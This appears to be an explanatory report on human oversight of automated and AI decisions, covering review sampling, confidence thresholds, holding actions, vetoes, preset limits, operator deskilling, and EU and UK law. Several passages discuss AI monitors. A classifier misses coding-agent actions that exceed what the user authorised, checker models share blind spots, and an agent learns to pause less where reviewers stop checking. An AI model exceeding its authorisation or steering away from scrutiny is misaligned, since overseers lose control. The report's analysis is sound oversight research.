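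Reviewing a random sample of decisions leaves most individual errors uncorrected, but it shows how common errors are among cases that nobody would otherwise look at. Sampling is reasonable for small refunds but a poor choice for an action that could wipe a database.

With agents, it also matters which part of the work the reviewer samples. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace errors through 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, but its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. The model may have got some details wrong, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer should check an agent's early steps as well as its final output.

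### Checking the riskiest cases

Reviewers find more errors for the same effort if they start with the cases most likely to be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) describes software that extracts clinical trial results into tables and flags an entry for review when its two AI agents disagree.

| Entries reviewed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 91.70% |
| 15.6%, chosen at random | 93.00% |
| 15.6%, chosen by disagreement | 95.22% |

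The flagged entries contained 40% of the errors. The other 60% were in unflagged entries, including any errors that both agents made in the same way, so reviewers would also need to check a small random sample of those entries.

People can also rank cases by an agent's stated confidence, if it is lower when the agent is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems that audited 750 medical cases, for example deciding whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. A clinician would review the cases in which a system's confidence fell below a threshold. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same target of 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more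 clearly, so fewer of its right answers went to review.

Chatrath and colleagues had no clinician review these cases and assumed that a reviewer would settle 90% of them correctly. GPT-5.4's arrangement would miss the target if the true figure were below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5's would miss it below 67.7%. The results in *From Days to Minutes* suggest that 90% may be optimistic. Clinicians who graded the urgency of the same case twice gave the same answer 75.8% of the time. When two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the clinicians could have been right at most 88% of the time. However, urgency grading is a different task from auditing and may not always have one right answer.

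The results also imply that about 11% of all cases with Sonnet 5, and 13% with GPT-5.4, would be decided wrongly without human review. The difference in how much review the two systems need is uncertain, because a system can apply only the thresholds that its confidence scores allow. Two other systems with identical accuracy needed review for 61.9% and 33.9% of cases, and the one with the better confidence ranking needed more.

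### Letting another model check first

A classifier can check every action without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version of the one that outperformed the testers. That earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary agent actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

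Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, which is an invented rate. The classifier would flag about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would face 48 decisions instead of 10,000, and one in six of those actions would be dangerous. The two dangerous actions that the classifier missed would go ahead without review.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

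Having a person check everything after the classifier may add very little. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Adding their checks to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People improve on a machine's judgements more when they make different mistakes from it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared ways of judging whether a business agent had completed its tasks. A model alone was right 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and people working with the model 82.1%. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

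### How to tell whether anyone is reviewing

Managers often look at the approval rate, because it is easy to count. In the terms used earlier for a reviewer's effect on accuracy, where *a* is the share of requests that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones she stops and *s* the share of right ones she rejects:

approval rate = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − c)

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests. Suppose 99% of requests are right. A perfect reviewer rejects only the wrong ones, so she approves 99%. A colleague who rejects one request in 100 at random, without reading any, also approves 99% but catches only 1% of the errors. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which would be the correct rate if 97% of the requests were safe. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or its users may have stopped reading. People interviewed and surveyed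 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because of fatigue and time pressure.

A bank can measure *c* directly by planting errors. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks occasionally insert a wrong proposal among an agent's real ones, intercept it before it can do harm, and record whether the reviewer catches it. The bank needs to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches 17 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. Counting how many sound proposals she rejects gives *s*, which shows whether she catches errors by rejecting almost everything.

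Hsu and colleagues also recommend recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. These records are better evidence of bad review than of good review. Someone who approves a page of code in two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes five minutes may have been doing something else. If the log shows that reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that works without approval for each action, whatever its settings require. Many users could not apply this test, since only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

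A second reviewer can recheck a sample of approved requests, provided she can't see the first decision. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a reviewer who could see the automatic labels while checking them against records of agents' work, and who confirmed all of a record's labels in a single step for 67 of 90 records. Agreement can also be high because one answer is much more common than the other. For a label on whether an agent had verified its work, the reviewer answered no in 75 of 81 cases, so software that always answered no would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. A company that rechecks approvals should therefore report how many wrong approvals the second reviewer found, separately from how often the two reviewers agreed.

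## How can a machine act at once and leave the judgement to people?

A machine can take the urgent step, or the routine ones, without taking over the whole decision. Designers can arrange this in four main ways: a holding action that gives people time to decide, a set period in which a person can veto the machine's action, limits that people set in advance, and a rule that passes uncertain cases to a person.

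### Buying time with a holding action

A holding action is a reversible automatic step that causes little disruption and delays harm while a person decides. When the pump alarm sounds, the controller immediately cuts the pump to half load, which slows the damage to the bearing, and shows the operator what it has done. She checks the pump and either stops it or returns it to full load.

In the earlier pump calculation, automatic stopping cost $20,000 per alarm. Leaving the decision to the operator cost $56,000 if she was in time for half of the alarms, and $10,400 if she was always in time. Suppose that reducing the load costs $2,000 per alarm in lost output and always gives her enough time:

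cost with holding action = $2,000 + $10,400 = $12,400

This works better than both alternatives because the controller acts quickly and the operator still rejects most of the false alarms. Automatic stopping would be cheaper only if the load reduction cost the plant more than $9,600 per alarm.

If the operator were still too late for one alarm in ten, the cost would rise to about $21,500 per alarm, and the plant would do better to stop the pump automatically. The load reduction is worthwhile only if it gives her enough time for at least about 92% of alarms. The plant can limit this cost by having the controller stop the pump if she hasn't decided by the last safe moment. Being late for one alarm in ten would then cost about $13,400 per alarm.

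Stock exchanges use holding actions too, such as the five-second pause that interrupted the 2010 flash crash. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, notes that such a circuit breaker needs only a limit on how far prices may move, not a model of the market. That makes it easy to build, but the assurance it gives is weak, because traders can still provoke each other's algorithms into harmful behaviour without reaching the limit.

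The main weakness of holding actions is that many dangers don't allow for one. If a turbine has lost its load, the only useful response is to cut off the steam, which is the full trip. Slowing a pump may let the liquid set hard in the pipe. When Spanish power plants disconnected to protect themselves, they pushed up the voltage for their neighbours. On the child-protection hotline, a visit by an investigator can't serve as a holding action because nobody can undo it.

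In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) says that in such cases the plant should shut down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

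### Acting unless someone objects

A timed veto is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The pump controller displays "stopping in five minutes" with the readings that caused the alarm, and stops the pump unless the operator cancels. The countdown ends while there is still time to save the pump.

If *v* is the chance that she decides before the countdown ends, and the other figures stay the same, the cost per alarm is:

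cost with veto = $20,000 − v × $9,600

If an operator is in time for half of the alarms, each alarm now costs the plant $15,200 on average instead of $56,000. The cost is lower because when she is late, the plant now stops a pump, perhaps needlessly, instead of losing one. She is no faster and no better at judging alarms than before.

| Arrangement | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Operator must approve, in time for half of alarms | $56,000 |
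| Automatic stop | $20,000 |
| Automatic stop unless the same operator vetoes it | $15,200 |
| Automatic load reduction, then the operator decides | $12,400 |

Some heart patients wear a vest containing a defibrillator that works this way. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates and sounds an alarm, and a patient who is still conscious can press two buttons to hold off the shock. *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin et al., 2018) reported a trial that gave 1,524 patients the vest. Over about 90 days, 20 of them received an appropriate shock and nine an inappropriate one, so the buttons did not prevent every needless shock.

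In this design, a patient who doesn't press the buttons has probably lost consciousness and needs the shock, so silence is useful evidence. The main weakness of a timed veto is that it treats an operator's silence as consent, when she may not have seen the message or may be dealing with another alarm. This is tolerable for the pump because a mistaken automatic action does less harm than a mistaken failure to act. A hotline that sent an investigator unless a worker objected within ten minutes would make many irreversible visits on its busiest days, when workers had the least time to object.

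### Setting limits in advance

With pre-authorised limits, an accountable person decides in advance how far the machine may act without approval. A plant manager might let the controller run the pump anywhere between 70% and 100% of full speed, changing it by no more than five percentage points every ten minutes. The controller logs each change and needs the operator's approval to exceed the limits. Once a week an engineer audits the log and adjusts the limits.

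Google moved to this arrangement for cooling its data centres. From 2016, software recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google let the software apply the settings itself. The automatic system chooses settings every five minutes. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had found the recommendations useful but said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Their complaint was about workload, not about harm arriving before they could respond.

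Each time, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and looks for the most efficient action that meets the safety constraints. Google built in several safeguards:

- The software discards actions if it has low confidence in them.
- It checks the chosen action against constraints that the operators have defined.
- The local control system in the data centre checks the action again, against its own constraints.
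- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls take over.

Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting that this would limit savings. Gasparik and colleagues report that energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier recommendations saved around 40%. These are Google's own figures and may not measure the same thing, but at face value, operators acting on advice saved more energy than the automatic system did within its tight limits. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save.

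*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, fairer test of a similar system at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and generally kept within the comfort limits about as well as the ordinary controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these as two field experiments, not as evidence of lasting, large-scale use.

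Luo and colleagues also found that the limits are hard to write down, which is the main weakness of this design. Building managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they struggled to list every unacceptable situation beforehand. The final list had 59 limits on what the AI could do and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. A forgotten limit is more dangerous than either problem, because the AI can break it without triggering a warning.

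Bainbridge points out that automatic control can also hide a developing fault, by compensating for a failing part so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. For example, if a worn pump moves less liquid, the controller may keep the flow normal by running the pump faster. The plant therefore needs an alarm on how much the controller is compensating as well as on the flow. Luo and colleagues' system learned to correct for some badly calibrated sensors, which helped it save energy but might also keep people from noticing as soon that a sensor needed attention.

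The weekly audit can improve the limits but can't undo a bad action the machine has already taken. The limits therefore have to cap the total harm that can build up between audits. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that should have done this, but it wasn't connected. Manheim proposes letting people revise limits at their own pace as conditions change, while the machine acts at full speed within the current ones. If the machine detects an unusual change in its data, it stops and waits for a review. Manheim knew of no such system when he proposed this in 2018.

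Data centres have since found uses for both advice and automatic control. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI cooling systems, describes software that automatically adjusts the liquid cooling of AI chips. The chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but conventional controls take three to five minutes to respond because they react only once the coolant has warmed up. Phaidra's software monitors the power supply instead, which the company says cuts the delay to under ten seconds. Speed is a real reason for automatic control here, although the figures come from the seller. But the conventional controls are also automatic, so the gain comes from using an earlier signal, not from removing a person. Another Phaidra product only gives advice. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that the operator Aligned is installing it as a read-only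 system to help staff find faults and their causes.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model can also decide the clear cases itself and ask a person about the rest. The rule for when to ask compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, *E* the cost of a wrong decision, and *A* the cost of asking, including the person's time and any harm from the delay. The model should ask when:

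p × E > A, or equivalently p > A / E

If a wrong refund costs $100 and a review costs $2, the software should refer the decision to a reviewer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If she gets a share *h* of her cases wrong, a review is worthwhile only when (p − h) × E > A, where p is the software's chance of being wrong, E is the cost of an error and A is the cost of a review. If she is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold rises to 3%.

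The pump needs two thresholds because the model can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose it estimates the chance *q* that each alarm is real. Stopping the pump costs $20,000, and ignoring the alarm costs an average of $500,000 × q. With the operator's error rates from before, reducing the load and asking her costs $4,000 + $42,000 × q. The cheapest choice is then:

| Model's estimate that the alarm is real | Cheapest choice |
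|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | Ignore the alarm |
| 0.9% to 38% | Reduce the load and ask the operator |
| Above 38% | Stop the pump |

A 50% alarm should trigger a stop without being referred to the operator. The fault is as likely to be absent as real, but the loss from a failure is so large that stopping is clearly right. The operator is most useful for alarms that are probably false but too dangerous to ignore. Whether she can keep up depends on how many of these there are.

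The weakness of this design is that the model has to estimate *p* or *q* itself. If it is confident but wrong, its estimate of *p* is low, so under the rule it doesn't consult the operator. Suppose a new kind of bearing fault produces vibrations that the model rates as almost certainly harmless. If 5% of those alarms are real, ignoring an alarm costs $25,000 on average, while consulting the operator would have cost $6,100. The operator can't correct these errors, however good her judgement, because she never sees the alarms.

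A second model may not catch them either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this problem for AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Let *b* be the chance that the first model makes an error in a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

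The covariance is positive if the first model tends to err in the same cases where the checker tends to miss errors. Suppose one case in ten is hard. In hard cases, the first model errs 50% of the time and the checker misses 80% of its errors. In the other cases, the first model errs 5% of the time and the checker misses 10% of its errors. Multiplying the average rates gives an uncaught error in 1.6% of cases, but the true figure is about 4.5%.

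Ghanem argues that models with similar training are especially likely to share blind spots, because a checker similar to the model that made an error will also fail to detect it. He treats this as a hypothesis when the same kind of model writes, defends and tests software, though studies of pairs of models support it. A company can test it by planting errors from other sources and measuring whether the checker misses a larger share of the first model's own errors than of the planted ones. If it does, the checker is less independent than it appears.

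A checker that works differently is safer. The plant could stop the pump whenever the bearing exceeds a fixed temperature, whatever the model predicts. It could also have the operator inspect a random sample of the alarms that the model dismissed. A person's check is independent only if she forms her own view first, since Ghanem notes that reading the machine's result makes her errors more likely to match the machine's.

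### Asking at fixed points

Designers can choose in advance the steps at which a person always gives guidance, rather than relying on the model to identify when it needs help. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human intervention in a system that turns a research idea into a finished paper. The system's AI agents work through 23 stages, including searching the literature, designing and running experiments, and writing up the results.

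The researchers ran the system on ten machine-learning topics at each level. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted 5 or higher as acceptance. Some runs produced no valid paper.

| Level | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
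| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 early and late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 stages between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 87.5% for CoPilot, excluding the two runs without a valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven papers accepted, Step-by-Step had five and Full-Auto had two.

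CoPilot included both early and late guidance, which helped in different ways. Early guidance made experiments feasible, for instance by cutting one design from 240 combinations to 60. Late guidance kept the papers' claims in line with their results, but it couldn't supply evidence that an experiment had failed to produce.

One topic shows how an error can survive automatic checks. The system was comparing eight ways of testing models on small datasets, and in the Full-Auto run all eight gave identical zeros. An internal check warned about this, but the run continued. The paper then passed the check for invented numbers, since the zeros were real measurements. In the CoPilot run, the system had guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, and its paper scored 8 instead of 4.

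The comparison is too small to show that six interventions are better than 23, since a difference between seven and five accepted papers could easily be chance. Results also vary a lot between runs. In a separate test on the same topics, the fully automatic system averaged 5.62 when the researchers kept the best of three attempts, higher than Step-by-Step's score. Step-by-Step covered all of CoPilot's stages, so it is unclear why it did worse. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise.

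The paper also leaves it unclear how much human effort each level would take. Its results table lists six interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. The researchers wrote the guidance in advance and had no live reviewers, so the experiment couldn't measure fatigue. People approving 23 stages might well do worse than the prewritten guidance.

The system can also pause when it is uncertain. It learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher has overruled it and less often where she usually approves. This saves time if her approvals are careful. If she approves without reading, as many users of coding agents do, the system will learn to pause less often at the stages she isn't checking.

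### Whether people keep the skill they need

All four designs keep a person for the cases that the machine can't settle. Bainbridge objects that someone who only handles emergencies loses the skill and awareness needed to handle them. An operator who used to run the pump by hand may become clumsy at the controls after years of watching a screen, and she may have to take over just when the pump is behaving strangely. She also needs to know how the plant works, and Bainbridge argues that people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Early automated plants could draw on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, but later generations of operators would not have those skills.

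Even a highly skilled operator also has to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control to get a feel for the process. An operator called back by an alarm has no such preparation. Constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because studies of attention found that people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. A holding action that provides five minutes may therefore be enough for an operator who has been running the pump all morning, but not for one who has just walked in.

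Passing only uncertain cases to people may make the problem worse. Bainbridge notes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A worker who sees only unusual alarms has little chance to learn what an ordinary one looks like.

Recent evidence from medicine supports part of the objection. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

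This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second, which could have left doctors more tired or rushed. The study also covered only three months after the centres introduced AI, so it can't show whether the fall lasted.

The result also casts doubt on simply rotating between work with and without AI. After the AI arrived, the centres used it on some days and not on others, and the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they were still using. They may instead have come to expect the AI to point things out and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, telling each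 doctor how often she finds adenomas without AI might help more than extra practice, but the study tested neither remedy.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to retain these mental skills better. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about knowledge and judgement better than her worry about physical control, though the sample was small.

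Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Operators can use a simple simulator to learn how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she recommends training in general strategies rather than specific responses. Practice can maintain an operator's skill, but to know what her pump has been doing for the past hour, she also needs a display of recent changes and enough time to read it.

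Practice on real decisions costs money. If the plant asked the operator about an alarm with a 50% chance of being real, instead of stopping the pump at once, the expected cost would rise from $20,000 to $25,000. A cheaper method is to let the machine act while the operator records what she would have done, before she sees its decision. She then learns what the inspection found. This takes only her time, exposes her to easy cases as well as hard ones, and lets the plant check regularly whether she could still take over.

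## What does the law require, and who answers for errors?

An arrangement that performs well in tests may still be illegal. Two EU laws limit how far an organisation can leave decisions to software. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee riskier AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about individuals. The AI Act could apply to both the factory pump and the child-protection hotline. The GDPR's restriction matters only for the hotline, because stopping a pump isn't a decision about a person. Neither law governs the agency in Allegheny County, so the hotline in this section is an imaginary European one with a similar tool.

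### What the AI Act means by oversight

The oversight duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

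- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. A controller that slows the pump at once and lets the operator reverse the change could comply, and so could one that runs the pump within pre-authorised limits. Article 14 therefore allows a human on the loop, but full automation in which nobody watches or can intervene would be hard to reconcile with it. Because the oversight must fit the risk, an action that nobody can undo arguably calls for approval beforehand.

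Some of these duties are easier to meet on paper than in practice. A maker can warn users about automation bias in the manual, but in Skitka's experiment even explaining the bias did not reduce omission errors. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does require approval before anyone acts in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as people working alone. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. An officer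 can't lift it on the spot, even if a case seems urgent.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that these rules suit AI agents badly because companies build agents to work largely without people. They also point out that many agents won't count as high-risk, so Article 14 won't apply to them.

### When the duties begin

Article 14's oversight duty does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline.

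| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when the duties start | Only after a significant change in design |
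| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If the hotline's software counts as high-risk and the agency installs it before December 2027, the agency could have until 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

### Whether the pump is covered

A fixed mechanical trip, such as a weight that strikes a lever when a turbine spins too fast, falls outside the Act because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A learned model that monitors the pump meets that definition, so the next question is whether it is a *safety component*.

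Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include "timing or latency errors" among the possible failures. A controller could therefore be a safety component solely because making the right decision too late would endanger people or property.

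Software that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, or to a regulated product that an outside body must assess. In its draft examples for infrastructure, the European Commission excludes predictive maintenance that is only one precaution among several and that the system can safely run without. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of software that forecasts maintenance on a gas pipeline while separate safety systems keep working. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water supply, by contrast, is a safety component.

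Leaving the decision to a person also doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald lists software that detects anomalies in critical grid functions as high-risk, although the Commission describes the software as supporting decisions. Yet the Commission's examples exclude a system that warns grid operators of a likely outage from the high-risk category, because a false warning would not itself cause an outage. That reasoning doesn't account for the omission errors that a missing warning could cause.

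The draft guidelines on products take a broader view of maintenance than the infrastructure examples do. They treat detecting wear in safety-related parts as a possible safety function, along with triggering a safe stop. The Commission wrote both drafts before the July amendments, so the final versions may resolve the conflict. For now, the likely position of the pump software is:

| What the software does | Is it a safety component? |
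|---|---|
| Adjusts the pump's speed to save energy | No, unless a malfunction would endanger people |
| Forecasts wear so that the plant can plan repairs, with separate safety systems in place | Probably not |
| Forecasts wear in a part whose failure could injure someone | Unclear from the drafts |
| Stops the pump to protect people nearby | Yes |

If the pump supplies drinking water, a safety component would fall under the critical-infrastructure rules. In an ordinary factory, it would fall under the machinery rules, which the July amendments changed. Article 14 will not apply to machinery directly, but the Commission must add equivalent oversight requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation for machinery with high-risk AI components. Designers do not yet have a final text to work from.

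Article 14 would not require anyone to approve an automatic pump stop, so the plant doesn't need urgency as a defence. Urgency can affect what kind of oversight fits the context. If a pump would wreck itself in thirty seconds, it makes sense for people to set the limits beforehand and review the stops afterwards. Urgency would not excuse a plant that had nobody monitoring the system or no safe way to interrupt it. Process-safety rules may also limit how much protection the plant can credit to either the operator or the software.

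### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

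An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that the lender made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

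The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

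Under the judgment, not every influential score counts as a decision. The judgment sets no percentage for how often people must follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it. Frequent agreement alone might not settle the question, just as it didn't for Durham's custody officers. A court would probably want to know what else the decision-maker considered and whether she could realistically have decided otherwise.

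### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026, and the old rules still apply to decisions made before then.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify. An employee clicking "approve" without the time or authority to disagree seems unlikely to qualify, but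 the Act doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

The larger change is to the rules for decisions that fail the test. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says the UK permits them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use *special category data*, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis.

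| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted with safeguards |
| What makes a decision automated | "Solely" automated, which can include a score that others draw on strongly | No meaningful human involvement |
| Decisions using sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest laid down in law | Restrictions of a similar kind |

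### The hotline under these rules

An investigator's visit probably affects a family significantly enough for both laws to apply. If the software sent an investigator for every score above 18 with no worker involved, the decision would be automated under either test. Automatically closing calls that score below some threshold might count too, since it could leave a child in danger.

The answer is less certain when a worker makes the decision, as in Allegheny. Workers there departed from the "mandatory" label far more often than lenders departed from a poor SCHUFA score, and they had other information to rely on. But they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the label, which made it harder than following it. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, whereas a hotline agency both holds the score and makes the decision. A court might therefore examine the whole process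 instead of treating the score alone as a decision.

In Britain, the agency could not rely on the permissive rule if its score used records of health or addiction treatment, as a family risk score might well do. It would then need a legal basis and a substantial public interest to make any decision without meaningful human involvement.

It is less clear whether the AI Act would class the hotline's score as high-risk. Annex III covers software that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. Recital 58 mentions healthcare, social security and social services that protect people in cases such as illness or old age. The European Commission's draft examples exclude tools that don't evaluate eligibility. A score used to decide whether to investigate a family doesn't obviously evaluate eligibility, although that argument is weaker if the agency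 also uses the score to decide who is offered help. Annex III also covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for emergency services, and this might include some hotlines.

Urgency is not a general defence for automating decisions on the hotline. The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data to protect someone's life, but Article 22 does not include this among its exceptions for automated decisions. The exceptions for contracts and consent would not help either, because an agency has no contract with the family and could hardly ask for consent before an investigation. A parliament could pass a law authorising automatic dispatch in defined emergencies, with safeguards. Without such a law, an agency that believes a child is in immediate danger should get a worker to decide quickly. The GDPR has no exception for staff shortages either.

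### Reasons, appeal and a responsible person

If an investigator visits a family, the parents may want to know why, to challenge the decision before someone who can change it, and to hold somebody responsible if it was unjustified. Defenders of human decisions argue that only a person can meet all these demands. This accountability argument doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than the software.

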